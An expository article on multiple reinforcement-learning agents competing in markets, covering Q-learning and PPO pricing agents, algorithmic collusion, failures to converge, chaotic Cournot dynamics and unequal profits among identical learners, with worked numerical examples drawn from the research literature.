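# Several reinforcement learners in one market: competition, unequal profits and failure to converge

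## Background: learning agents, markets and what it means to converge

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, called an agent, tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and over time shifts toward the actions that have brought the highest rewards. Most of the theory concerns a single agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed. A market with several learning sellers or traders breaks that assumption, because what one agent earns from a price depends on the prices the others choose, and the others are still learning too.

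Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, trained three identically designed traders together in a simulated stock market. On average over 250 simulated sessions, one gained about $129,000, another lost about $5,000, and the third, which never found a strategy that worked, lost about $45,000.

### A seller that learns its price

In a simple example, a seller's product costs 1 to make, and the seller can charge either 1.47 or 1.93. It has one rival, and it doesn't know how the rival sets prices or how buyers respond to them. Each period, the seller observes a state (here, the prices both sellers charged last period), picks a price and earns a profit. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose a price in each state. The seller also values future profit, but multiplies it by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, for each period of delay, so profit two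 periods ahead counts δ² times as much as profit now.

Q-learning keeps a table with one cell for every pair of state and action. The cell holds Q(s, a), an estimate of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each period the agent updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + δ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

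Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in s′ over all available actions a′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.93 last period, α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and one seller's current estimate for undercutting is 6.00. That seller charges 1.47, the rival stays at 1.93, and the seller earns 0.3679. If the best estimate in the next state is 5.00, the bracket comes to 0.3679 + 0.95 × 5.00 = 5.118, and the cell moves to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 5.118 = 5.868. Now suppose the rival has learned to charge 1.47 in that same situation. The seller earns only 0.2229, and if the best next estimate is 4.50, the cell drops to 5.775 instead. The same action in the same state leads to a different update because the rival has changed, which is called non-stationarity.

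An agent that always took the best-looking action would learn little about the others, so it also needs to explore by sometimes picking an action at random. The probability of doing so usually shrinks as training goes on. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, survey the proofs that, with such exploration and suitable learning rates, Q-learning finds the best policy for a single agent in a finite, unchanging problem. This guarantee no longer holds in general when the agent has rivals that are also exploring and learning.

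Much of the economic work uses Q-learning anyway. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, chose it partly because a few parameters with a clear economic meaning describe it completely. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms use it widely. Q-learning is also slow. With 15 possible prices and a memory of both sellers' last prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells, and the algorithm updates only one of them each period. With settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, learning took 850,000 periods on average, which is about 97 years at one price change an hour. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), learning is also delayed because a seller cannot learn that undercutting brings retaliation while its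 rival still prices at random and so does not retaliate.

A table becomes impractical once the state includes variables such as inventory or trading volume, which can take many values. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one estimate per action. Fernández Vicente's traders use a network with ten inputs, three layers of 32 units and 605 outputs, one for each combination of 11 buying quotes, 11 selling quotes and 5 rates of reducing inventory. Because all states share the same network, one update changes the estimates for many of them. The agent also stores its past experience and retrains on samples of it, in this case every 200 steps. When other agents are learning at the same time (co-learners), some of the stored experience reflects behavior they have since abandoned.

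Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action. The agent gathers a batch of experience, works out which actions did better than expected, makes several passes over the batch to raise their probabilities, and then gathers a new batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a limit on the credit an agent gets for changing its policy in each round. The training objective uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and gives no further credit for improvement outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a seller charged 1.93 with probability 0.30 and this went well, raising the probability above 0.36 in that round earns no further credit. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with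 the limit and −0.39 without it. Each of those tasks had only one agent, whereas in a market an agent's limit doesn't restrain changes in its competitors' policies.

### Several learners in one market

Game theorists model such a market as a repeated game, or as a Markov game if it also has a changing state. Zhang and colleagues define a Markov game by its agents, its states, the actions open to each agent, a rule for how the state changes, a reward function for each agent and a discount factor. Unlike in the single-agent problem, the rewards and the changes of state depend on every agent's actions. An independent learner makes no use of this structure. It learns from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Calvano and colleagues and Fernández Vicente both set up their agents this way.

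In price competition, also called Bertrand competition, firms set prices at the same time and buyers then decide how much each firm sells. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reduces the model of Calvano and colleagues to the two prices used above. Buyers choose one of two similar products or neither. The profits per period are as follows, with the seller's first and the rival's second.

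| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.93 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.2229, 0.2229 | 0.3679, 0.1180 |
| Seller charges 1.93 | 0.1180, 0.3679 | 0.3375, 0.3375 |

A best response is the choice that earns the most given the others' choices. If the rival charges 1.93, the seller earns 0.3679 by charging 1.47 and 0.3375 by charging 1.93. If the rival charges 1.47, the seller earns 0.2229 at 1.47 and 0.1180 at 1.93, so 1.47 is the best response in both cases. The rival faces the same payoffs, so the only cell where neither seller would gain by changing its own price is the one where both charge 1.47, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Both would earn 51 percent more at the monopoly price of 1.93 if each could count on the other to keep charging it.

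Repeating the game can add equilibria. Suppose each seller charges 1.93 if both did so last period, and 1.47 otherwise. Sticking to this policy earns 0.3375 every period, which at δ = 0.95 is worth 6.75 in total. Undercutting earns 0.3679 once and 0.2229 in every later period, which is worth 4.60. Neither seller gains by deviating, so the high price is also a Nash equilibrium. With two prices and a one-period memory, there are 16 policies per seller and 256 pairs. den Boer and colleagues checked every pair and found between one and three equilibria, depending on δ and on how much the sellers explore, with always charging 1.47 an equilibrium in every case.

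In quantity (Cournot) competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the market price falls as total output rises. In an early simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, discussed by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learners produced less than the single-round Nash quantity, which kept the price up. They produced even less when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such agents cannot punish each other for raising output, so the high price may have come from poor learning.

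A market maker continuously offers to buy an asset at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. A wide spread earns more per trade, but the market maker loses the order to anyone who quotes a better price. This resembles Bertrand competition but is more intense, since the best quote may take the whole order. The market maker also holds inventory whose value moves with the market, so it can lose money, whereas a seller in the table above earns a profit of at least 0.1180. Colliard (2025) models little more than the pricing. A million clients arrive one after another. For each client, every market maker quotes either a random price or the price with the highest estimated profit, then averages its realised profit into the estimate for the price it quoted. This is the Q-learning update with δ set to 0.

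### The profit index

To compare markets with different costs and demand, Calvano and colleagues rescale profit:

profit index = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

Average profit is the profit per firm at the end of the run. Nash profit is what a firm earns in the equilibrium of a single round, and monopoly profit is what it earns when the firms maximise their joint profit. In the two-price market, the index is 0 when both firms charge 1.47 and 1 when both charge 1.93. Because Nash profit is defined for a single round, an index well above 0 can be compatible with a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

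Averaging profits across firms can hide large differences between them. If one seller settles at a price of 1.47 and the other at 1.93, their average profit is 0.243 and the index is about 0.17, which looks like a fairly competitive market. Computed separately for each firm, the index is 1.27 for the seller charging 1.47 and −0.92 for the other. The index also depends on which prices the firms can choose. In the model of Calvano and colleagues, when the exact Nash price is not available, two firms charging the nearest price above it already score about 0.12.

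### Four meanings of convergence

Researchers use the word "converged" for at least four different findings, and a run can meet one of these standards while failing the rest.

Convergence usually means that policies stop changing. Calvano and colleagues end a session once the action with the highest estimated value in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods, or after a billion periods if that never happens. Nearly all sessions met the first criterion, but only when exploration had almost stopped. The test therefore shows that the policies had stopped changing under those conditions, and a new burst of exploration might well start them changing again. Prices can also keep moving after policies have settled, if the sellers' responses to each other form a cycle.

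Average profits may also level off, but this is weaker evidence of convergence. If two sellers kept taking turns undercutting each other, their joint average profit would stay at 0.243 while their policies kept changing. Profits and policies need not move together in practice either. When Fernández Vicente trained one learning trader against simple rule-based ones, the learner's buying quotes became more erratic after about the 150th session, yet its profits improved markedly around the 175th.

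Agents can converge without reaching a Nash equilibrium. To test for one, a researcher holds the other agents' policies fixed and computes how much the remaining agent could gain by switching to its best response. This gain is called the agent's exploitability. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, 50.5 percent of sessions ended at a Nash equilibrium, though the average loss from imperfect play was only about 0.2 percent. Their test checked only the states that the sellers reach after settling. Den Boer and colleagues required a best response in every possible state, and about 53 percent of their two-price runs settled on pairs of policies that failed this stricter test.

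Last, repeated runs may or may not end in the same place. Researchers repeat a simulation with different seeds, the numbers that fix its random draws. For 1,000 sessions between two identical sellers, Calvano and colleagues report these endings:

| How the session ended | Share of sessions | Average profit index | Share at a Nash equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both at the same constant price | 27.7% | 0.87 | 68.6% |
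| Constant but unequal prices | 36.6% | 0.86 | 66.1% |
| Cycle of two periods | 23.8% | 0.85 | 29.4% |
| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 0.79 | 2.5% |

The profit index is nearly the same in the first three rows, so the average alone, 0.85, doesn't show how different the sellers' final arrangements were.

### Three sources of unequal profit

Agents may earn different profits because they started from different conditions. A firm with lower costs, a better product or more information about the market will often earn more even at a Nash equilibrium, with no learning involved, so the useful comparison is between each firm's profit and its own equilibrium profit.

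A profit gap can also come from the algorithms. Two firms with the same costs may differ in learning rate or memory, or one may use DQN and the other PPO. The natural check is to swap the two algorithms and see whether the higher profit moves with them.

The remaining explanation is chance, which can produce unequal profits even among identical agents. One agent happens to try a good price when its rival is poorly placed to answer, and both then adapt to what followed. The sessions that ended at constant but unequal prices began with identical sellers. If the agents really face the same conditions, they all have the same expected profit before the run begins, and each should come out ahead about equally often over many seeds. When the same one keeps winning, something in the set-up probably favours it, perhaps the order in which the simulator handles their quotes. Distinguishing such an advantage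 from luck takes a good number of seeds. Fernández Vicente used five, and with three truly equal traders, one of them would finish first in at least four of five runs about one time in seven by chance.

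## Theory: why agents that learn at the same time may never settle

### What a co-learner changes

The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy for a lone agent rests on three conditions. The average reward for each action in each state must stay fixed, and so must the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The agent must go on trying every action in every state for ever. The learning rate must also shrink at a suitable speed, a requirement that Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, writes as

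Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞

If the learning rates have an infinite sum, the agent can correct any initial estimate, however bad, and if their squares have a finite sum, random errors average out. A rate of 1/t meets both conditions. A constant rate, like the 0.15 in the pricing example above, fails the second, so with random rewards the estimates keep fluctuating even when the agent has no rivals.

Co-learners needn't interfere with an agent's exploration or its learning rate. They break the condition of fixed rewards and transitions. Let uᵢ(s, a, b) be agent i's profit in state s when it takes action a and its rivals take b, and let πₜ(b | s) be the probability that the rivals' policies at time t give to b. Agent i's expected reward is then

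Rᵢ,ₜ(s, a) = Σ_b πₜ(b | s) × uᵢ(s, a, b)

The profit function u doesn't change over time, but the weights πₜ do, because the rivals keep revising their policies. The same weights enter the probability of reaching the next state s′:

Pₜ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b πₜ(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

If the rivals' policies are fixed, the subscript t drops out of both formulas. Agent i then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the guarantee applies again. The rewards would also become stable if every agent's policy eventually settled, but a proof for several learners would have to show that the policies do settle.

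In the two-price market, a seller's best price can change as its rival learns. Suppose both sellers charged 1.93 last period and δ is 0.95. If the rival always charges 1.93, undercutting is worth 7.36 and staying at 1.93 is worth 7.33, assuming the seller plays as well as possible afterwards. If the rival instead responds to any undercutting by charging 1.47 from then on, staying is worth 6.75 and undercutting only 4.60, as calculated earlier. Costs and buyers are the same in both cases. A seller that correctly learned early in training to undercut must unlearn this if the rival starts responding that way, and a shrinking learning rate makes unlearning harder. At a rate of 1/t, the ten-thousandth experience moves the estimate only one ten-thousandth of the way toward the new value.

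Rivals change their policies as they learn, so Possnig asks what each action would be worth if the rivals kept their current policies forever. An agent that estimates this value well and shifts its policy toward the best action is moving toward a best response to its rivals, while they do the same. The simplest version of this process involves no estimation.

### Best responses in a Cournot market

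Suppose several identical firms choose their outputs each round, and price minus unit cost equals 90 minus total output. Every firm knows this. It sees what its rivals produced last round and picks the output that would earn the most if they produced the same again. A firm that produces x while its rivals produce Y in total earns x × (90 − x − Y), which is highest at

x = 45 − Y/2

or at zero if this number is negative. With n firms, the Nash equilibrium is for each to produce 90/(n + 1). The table shows each firm's output when all the firms start from the same level and move at the same time.

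| Round | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 0 | 20.25 |
| 3 | 33.75 | 45 | 14.63 |
| 4 | 28.13 | 0 | 23.06 |
| 5 | 30.94 | 45 | 10.41 |
| 6 | 29.53 | 0 | 29.39 |
| 7 | 30.23 | 45 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 29.88 | 0 | 43.63 |
| 9 | 30.06 | 45 | 0 |
| 10 | 29.97 | 0 | 45 |
| Equilibrium | 30 | 22.5 | 18 |

With two firms, each firm's output converges to 30, but with three, it swings between 45 and 0 forever. With four firms, even if outputs start only one unit away from equilibrium, the swings grow until they reach the limits of 0 and 45, since output can't be negative and no firm ever wants to produce more than 45. R. D. Theocharis raised this problem with Cournot's solution in 1960.

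Each round multiplies the gap between output and equilibrium by −(n − 1)/2, where n is the number of firms. This is −0.5 with two firms, −1 with three and −1.5 with four. Each firm corrects for the market's whole error as if no other firm were correcting. When three firms each produce 45, the price falls 45 below cost and each loses 2,025. In the next round they all earn nothing. At the equilibrium each would have earned 506 every round.

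The result depends heavily on timing. If the three firms take turns, starting from zero, they produce 45, 22.5 and 11.25 in the first pass and 28.1, 25.3 and 18.3 in the second, and each firm's output approaches 22.5. The market can also settle if each firm moves only a fraction λ of the way to its best response. The multiplier then becomes 1 − λ(n + 1)/2, and the market settles whenever λ is below 4/(n + 1). Each firm therefore has to adapt more slowly as the number of firms grows, with the limit on λ falling from 1 for three firms to 0.4 for nine. A small learning rate has a similar effect, so the endless swings of three best-responding firms don't show that three Q-learners would do the same.

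### Chaos from steps of a fixed size

Gradient ascent is a more cautious rule. The firm works out how steeply its profit would change if it produced slightly more, and changes its output by that slope times a step size, η. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, proved that this rule can be chaotic in Cournot competition even when the firms are identical.

In their main case, buyers spend a fixed total, which can be set to 1, so the price is 1 divided by total output. If n firms have the same unit cost c and start from the same output, they stay alike, and each firm's output x follows

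new x = x + η × [ (n − 1)/(n²x) − c ]

Chaos occurs once η reaches 3(n − 1)/(n²c²).

A chaotic system follows an exact rule with no randomness, yet nobody can forecast it far ahead, because tiny differences in the starting point grow until they dominate. For example, with two firms and a unit cost of 1, the equilibrium output is 0.25 each and the threshold for η is 0.75. If η is 0.8, a market where both firms start at 0.300 diverges within ten rounds from one where both start at 0.301. Each firm produces 0.167 in the first market and 0.165 in the second after one round, 0.567 and 0.574 after two, and 0.120 and 0.123 after three, but 0.73 and 1.40 by round ten. A firm producing 1.40 loses 0.90 that round, whereas it would earn 0.25 at the equilibrium.

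Cheung and colleagues use Li and Yorke's definition of chaos. Under this definition, a system is chaotic if it has cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then separate again. Not every starting point has to behave this way, so a market can be chaotic in this sense even if some starting outputs lead into a regular cycle.

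Small steps avoid the problem here too. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies a small error by 1 − ηc²n²/(n − 1), so outputs that are already close will settle if η is less than two-thirds of the chaos threshold, which in the example means below 0.5. Cheung and colleagues accept that small steps should be stable, but they doubt that profit-seeking firms would choose them. They also emphasise that the threshold falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, so smaller steps can cause chaos in markets with many small firms. This is a little less striking given that the threshold is always 3/c times equilibrium output per firm, which falls at the same rate.

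In numerical checks of other demand curves, chaos set in at smaller steps when buyers responded less to price. In the fixed-spending market, even two firms that play best responses can fail to settle if one firm's unit cost is more than about 5.83 times the other's.

One explanation for the chaos is market power. Every firm adjusts its output to influence the price, and when all firms do this at once, the price swings uncontrollably. A proposed remedy is for firms to ignore this influence and follow a "proportional response" rule, under which a firm divides its budget among products in proportion to the revenue each one brought in last round. If spending on every product starts out positive, the rule converges to the market equilibrium, where supply meets demand at prices that firms take as given. That outcome is close to a Nash equilibrium only if each firm is small relative to the market,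 so the proof gives little reason to expect one in a market with two or three sellers.

### Whether any rule works in every game

Smaller steps or staggered timing let learning settle in these Cournot markets, but they might fail in a different game. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that no learning rule in one broad family converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. The rules in this family are deterministic and continuous, and they set the players' next strategies using only their current ones. A strategy may be mixed, meaning it assigns probabilities to actions.

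Milionis and colleagues' counterexample is a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the Nash equilibria form a closed loop of six straight segments. The loop has a hole in it and the space of all strategy pairs doesn't, so a continuous flow can't carry the whole space onto the loop, much as a rubber disc can't shrink onto its own rim without tearing. Under any learning rule that produces such a flow, players who start from certain strategies will therefore never reach the equilibria. Milionis and colleagues also found a whole region of games in which no rule of this kind converges even to approximate equilibria, meaning strategies from which players could gain at most about 0.09 by deviating when payoffs are on a scale from 0 to 1.

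The theorem doesn't directly cover the agents in a pricing simulation, because a Q-learner explores at random and its table holds more information than its current policy. Milionis and colleagues point out that some random rules reach approximate equilibria almost surely.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) details other limits of the result. The game in the proof is degenerate, meaning that it relies on coincidences in the payoffs that almost any small change would destroy. The definition of convergence is also strong. It requires a single measure of progress that keeps improving until play reaches an equilibrium, and that takes the same value at all equilibria connected to one another.

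Without that last requirement, convergent rules do exist. One picks an equilibrium and moves the players toward it in a straight line. Biggar and colleagues also construct a more elaborate rule for non-degenerate games, which splits the strategy space into regions and steers play toward a different equilibrium in each. But someone has to find the equilibria before these rules can take even one step, and computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no efficient method can do this for all games.

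Most of the 2026 paper's results concern this computational obstacle. If players could compute each step of the straight-line rule efficiently in every game, P would equal PPAD, and Nash equilibria would be easy to compute. An efficient version of the more elaborate rule would imply NP = RP, which would be even more surprising because it would give fast randomised algorithms for a huge range of problems that researchers consider intractable. Another theorem shows that if any convergent rule had steps and a measure of progress that were both easy to compute, PPAD would equal CLS, which is also unlikely.

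Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a rule with efficiently computable steps converges in every game, then P = PPAD. They show that the usual style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it, is unlikely to settle the conjecture. The conjecture limits only the work in each step, so a rule could meet its conditions and still need an astronomical number of steps.

These are worst-case results, and learning may settle more often in typical games. Hart and Mas-Colell had already shown that no simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium (one without randomisation) in every game that has one, if each player knows only its own payoffs and the last round of play. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, proved that a very simple rule nevertheless succeeds in all but a small fraction of such games. In each round, each player repeats its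 last action with some probability and otherwise switches to its best response. Because of the random repeats, sometimes only one player changes its action, which never happens with the three Cournot firms in the table.

This theorem does not establish that pricing algorithms will settle. It covers games with many players relative to the number of actions, whereas a typical pricing simulation has two or three sellers and perhaps 15 prices. It also excludes games in which players are indifferent between actions. Johnston and colleagues report that when the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows, the property behind their proof fails in a share of games that does not shrink to zero. They do not address how long convergence takes.

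### Price competition gives learners more to work with

Bertrand competition has much more structure than an arbitrary game, because a seller that charges more than its rivals can usually gain by undercutting them. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) uses this structure to prove convergence for "mean-based" algorithms, which almost never pick a price that has clearly earned less on average than another. Exp3, a common method that chooses prices with higher past earnings more often, is mean-based.

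The proof works by elimination. Suppose all buyers go to the cheapest seller. The highest available price is never the best choice, whatever a seller believes about its rivals, so every seller eventually stops charging it. The next price down is now the highest, and sellers drop it for the same reason. This repeats until only the Nash price or prices next to it remain. Bichler and colleagues proved this for identical sellers, with a finite list of prices and three standard models of demand, including the logit model used in the two-price example.

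In their experiments, however, Q-learning could keep prices high, and so could upper confidence bound (UCB), a method that favours prices it has tried less often, when a few sellers all ran the same version of it. UCB makes no random choices, so identical copies can end up exploring in step, each testing a high price while its rivals are also charging one. When sellers ran different algorithms, prices fell quickly to the Nash level.

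Exp3 is a no-regret learner, meaning that in the long run it earns on average almost as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* that this property is too weak to guarantee low prices, so it does not by itself explain the convergence.

High prices can coexist with no regret. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and buyers will pay up to 1 and go to the cheaper seller. Both sellers always post the same price, which varies from round to round so that, for any p between 0.37 and 1, it is at least p in a fraction 0.37/p of the rounds. The average price is then about 0.74, and each seller earns half of it, 0.37. A seller that had kept to a fixed price p would have taken the whole market whenever its rival charged more, and earned p × 0.37/p, which is also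 0.37. No fixed price would have earned more, so neither seller has any regret, even though the average price is far above the competitive price, which is close to zero.

However, either seller could nearly double its profit by slightly lowering each price it was about to charge. Swap regret measures how much a seller would have gained by replacing each price with another every time it charged that price. Maiti and colleagues proved that when two sellers with equal costs both eliminate swap regret, each one's profit falls to at most about one price step per unit of demand. If only one of them eliminates it, high prices can persist. With three or more sellers, two that eliminate swap regret are enough to bring prices down.

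The highest profit that ordinary no-regret learners can sustain shrinks exponentially as sellers join, and in the calculations of Maiti and colleagues it was negligible beyond five firms. These results show that some pair of no-regret learners could sustain high prices, but not whether a given pair would. This is why Exp3 can have no regret and still end up at the Nash price.

A seller may also do well by considering its rival's algorithm when choosing its own. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues found pairs of strategies that lead to near-monopoly prices, although neither strategy contains an explicit threat to punish undercutting. Neither seller would gain by changing its strategy if its rival kept the same one.

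### Memoryless Q-learning gets there slowly

Q-learning needs a separate analysis. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2026) studied two sellers in Bertrand-style games who keep one estimate per price and don't condition on past prices. If the sellers never explore, any price that both charge can persist forever, given suitable estimates. If they keep exploring with a small constant probability, the long-run share of time they spend at the Nash outcome approaches one as that probability approaches zero.

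The sellers reach the Nash price indirectly, through repeated cycles of undercutting. They undercut each other until one of them wins the market at a price that earns less than that seller estimated. Both then return to high prices, and the undercutting starts again. Each cycle lowers the estimate for some abandoned low price, which gradually corrects the sellers' overestimates of what low prices earn. Eventually the Nash price has the highest estimate for both sellers, and they keep charging it.

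Exploration also raises the estimates for poor prices again. When a seller tries a price, the target for its estimate is the profit it earned plus δ times the highest estimate in the table. Suppose the best price earns 0.50 a period and the seller tries one that earns only 0.05. At δ = 0.95, the best price is worth 10 and the poor price gets a target of 0.05 + 9.5 = 9.55, less than 5 percent lower. At δ = 0.5, the two figures are 1 and 0.55. A patient seller therefore has great difficulty telling bad prices from good ones. Its estimates move almost like a random walk, and Xu and Zhao found that the time to reach the Nash price grows faster than exponentially as δ rises.

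Some changes to how the sellers learn can shorten the time to convergence. If at least one seller stops exploring unprofitable prices, convergence takes a manageable time. If the sellers update their estimates for all prices each period, including those they didn't charge, high prices can't last even without exploration. Whether high prices can last therefore depends on the updating rule, and how long they last depends heavily on the discount factor and how the sellers explore. The learning rate has no simple effect, since at high δ raising it first shortens the time to convergence, then lengthens it, then shortens it again.

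This makes simulations in which exploration dies away harder to interpret. Such a run can end at a high price only because the sellers stopped exploring before the slow drift had finished. The theorem doesn't apply to the simulated sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study, which take last period's prices into account and can therefore learn to punish price cuts.

Convergence is not always slow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in a small Bertrand test with whole-number prices, independent Q-learners ended at the Nash price of 4, with no variation in the result. The same survey includes a Cournot market that has three equilibria instead of one because outputs must be whole numbers. In two of these equilibria, one firm produces 2 and earns 6, while an identical firm produces 4 and earns 12. Reaching a Nash equilibrium therefore wouldn't by itself give those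 firms equal profits.

### When the competitive equilibrium repels learners

Sellers with memory can settle at an equilibrium with high prices, while learning moves them away from the competitive equilibrium. Neither the Cournot swings nor the slow Q-learners illustrate this.

Possnig analyses agents that estimate the value of each action and move their policy toward the best one in ever smaller steps, with some random exploration. With small enough steps, the policies closely follow the differential equation

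change in policies = best responses − current policies

An equilibrium is stable under this equation if the policies return to it after a small disturbance. Possnig proved that the agents settle at a stable equilibrium with positive probability and never at an unstable one. This is because exploration keeps disturbing the policies, and an unstable equilibrium amplifies the disturbances.

In a Cournot market with two firms, this means that the outcome depends on what the agents observe. If they observe nothing about the past, they converge to the competitive equilibrium with certainty under standard assumptions about costs and demand. If they remember only whether last period's price was high or low, that equilibrium remains stable.

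Now suppose the two firms share a record with two values, A and B. A low price switches the record to the other value, and a high price leaves it unchanged. Suppose also that, by accident, both firms produce slightly less than the competitive output in A and slightly more in B. Each firm then prefers to be in A, where its rival produces less. In A, it has a reason to produce less, because lower output makes a low price less likely, and a low price would switch the record to B. In B, it has a reason to produce more, because a low price would switch the record back to A. Both reactions widen the original gap in output. This can't happen when the firms remember only the last price, because a low price then leads to the same record whichever one they started from, so their incentives are the same in both.

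Whether this feedback wins depends on its strength. At the competitive equilibrium, let BR′ be the slope of the ordinary one-round best response, which lies between −1 and 0 in this market. Possnig shows that the equilibrium is unstable exactly when

| BR′ + D | > 1, where D = δ × (P′_AB + P′_BA)/ω × u₂/u₁₁

P′_AB and P′_BA measure how much a little extra output raises the chance of switching from A to B and from B to A. u₂ is the effect of the rival's output on the firm's profit, u₁₁ is the curvature of that profit in the firm's own output, and ω is a scaling factor. So the competitive equilibrium becomes unstable when firms care enough about the future and the record responds sharply enough to output. When firms remember only whether the last price was high or low, the two switching effects cancel and D is zero.

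Possnig proves that, for a certain class of demand conditions and sufficiently patient firms, a collusive equilibrium exists in these circumstances. In this equilibrium, the firms produce less than the competitive amount in A and punish by producing more in B. Under a further stability condition, the agents learn this equilibrium with positive probability. In a simulation in the 2023 version of Possnig's paper, agents that started near the competitive equilibrium moved away from it and ended up near the collusive one.

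The result is narrower than the claim that learning algorithms collude. Someone has to choose the record, and the one in this example is quite peculiar. A positive probability may be far below one, and Possnig doesn't rule out policies that cycle without settling. The theory also assumes that each agent's estimates keep up with its rival's changing policy, but in practice the estimates of neural networks often lag behind. A later study, *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, extends the method to price competition and again finds that the outcome depends on the agents' information and the market conditions.

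Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, reach a stronger conclusion for firms that are not independent learners, because they hold explicit beliefs about one another's policies. Each firm plays a near-best response to its beliefs for a while, tests them against what it has observed, and draws new ones at random if they fail. A firm sometimes replaces beliefs that pass, but does so less often the more profit it expects. The probability is ξ raised to a power that increases with expected profit. With ξ = 0.01, a firm whose power is 1 replaces passing beliefs once in 100 tests on average, and one whose power is 2 does so once in 10,000.

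The least satisfied firm is the most likely to upset an arrangement, so the arrangements that last longest are those in which the worst-off firm does best. In repeated Cournot competition, if the firms are patient, remember enough of the past and observe it accurately enough, every outcome that survives in the long run gives each firm more than its competitive profit. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

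This is almost the opposite of what Xu and Zhao found, and the exploration rule is a large part of the reason. Their sellers explore just as often when they are earning well as when they are earning badly, so exploration is as likely to disrupt a profitable arrangement as an unprofitable one. The two models also differ in memory and in what the agents know about each other, so exploration doesn't explain all of the difference in results.

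Learners with enough memory and patience may reach a wide range of outcomes. *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality* (Cartea, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in repeated potential games, such learners can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each player at least as well off as it could make itself alone. In these games, a single function tracks every player's incentive to change its action. In financial markets, the assets that traders already own may also matter. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) finds that independent learners can generate lasting overpricing when the total supply of the asset is positive, because a higher price then raises the participants' combined wealth and gives them a common interest in keeping it high.

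## Theory: how one learner can earn more than another

### Identical firms in an entry game

Two identical firms decide each period whether to enter a market that has room for only one of them. A sole entrant earns 2, two entrants lose 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns 0. If the firms enter with probabilities x and y, the first firm's expected profit is

x × [2(1 − y) − y] = x(2 − 3y)

Entering therefore pays when y is below 2/3 and loses money when y is above it. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one firm always enters and the other always stays out. In the third, each firm enters with probability 2/3 and both earn nothing on average.

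The equal equilibrium might look like the natural end point for identical learners. But suppose both use gradient ascent, so that each firm changes its probability at a rate equal to the slope of its own expected profit:

rate of change of x = 2 − 3y

rate of change of y = 2 − 3x

Adding the two equations shows that x + y moves toward 4/3, its value at the equal equilibrium. Subtracting them shows that the gap x − y grows at a rate equal to three times its size until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. If the firms start 0.001 apart, on either side of 2/3, then after 2.17 units of time the first firm always enters and the second enters a third of the time. By time 2.5 the second firm has left the market, and the first earns 2 every period. A starting gap a thousand times smaller would delay this by only 2.3 units.

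The firm that leaves ends with a profit of 0, the same as it would have earned at the equal equilibrium, but it loses money before it leaves. When its rival has just begun to enter every time, the firm expects to lose 1/3 per period while the rival earns 1.

Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, proved a similar result for any number of firms when each extra entrant lowers the profit from entering by the same amount. Each learner uses only its own profits. It keeps a score for entering and a score for staying out, adds what it has just earned to the score of the action it took, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its score. With probability one, some firms end up always entering and the others never entering. The proof excludes markets whose capacity is a whole number, because one firm is then indifferent between entering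 and staying out. Every equilibrium in which firms randomise is a saddle point, which attracts the learning process from some directions and repels it in others, and the randomness of learning is enough to push the firms away from it.

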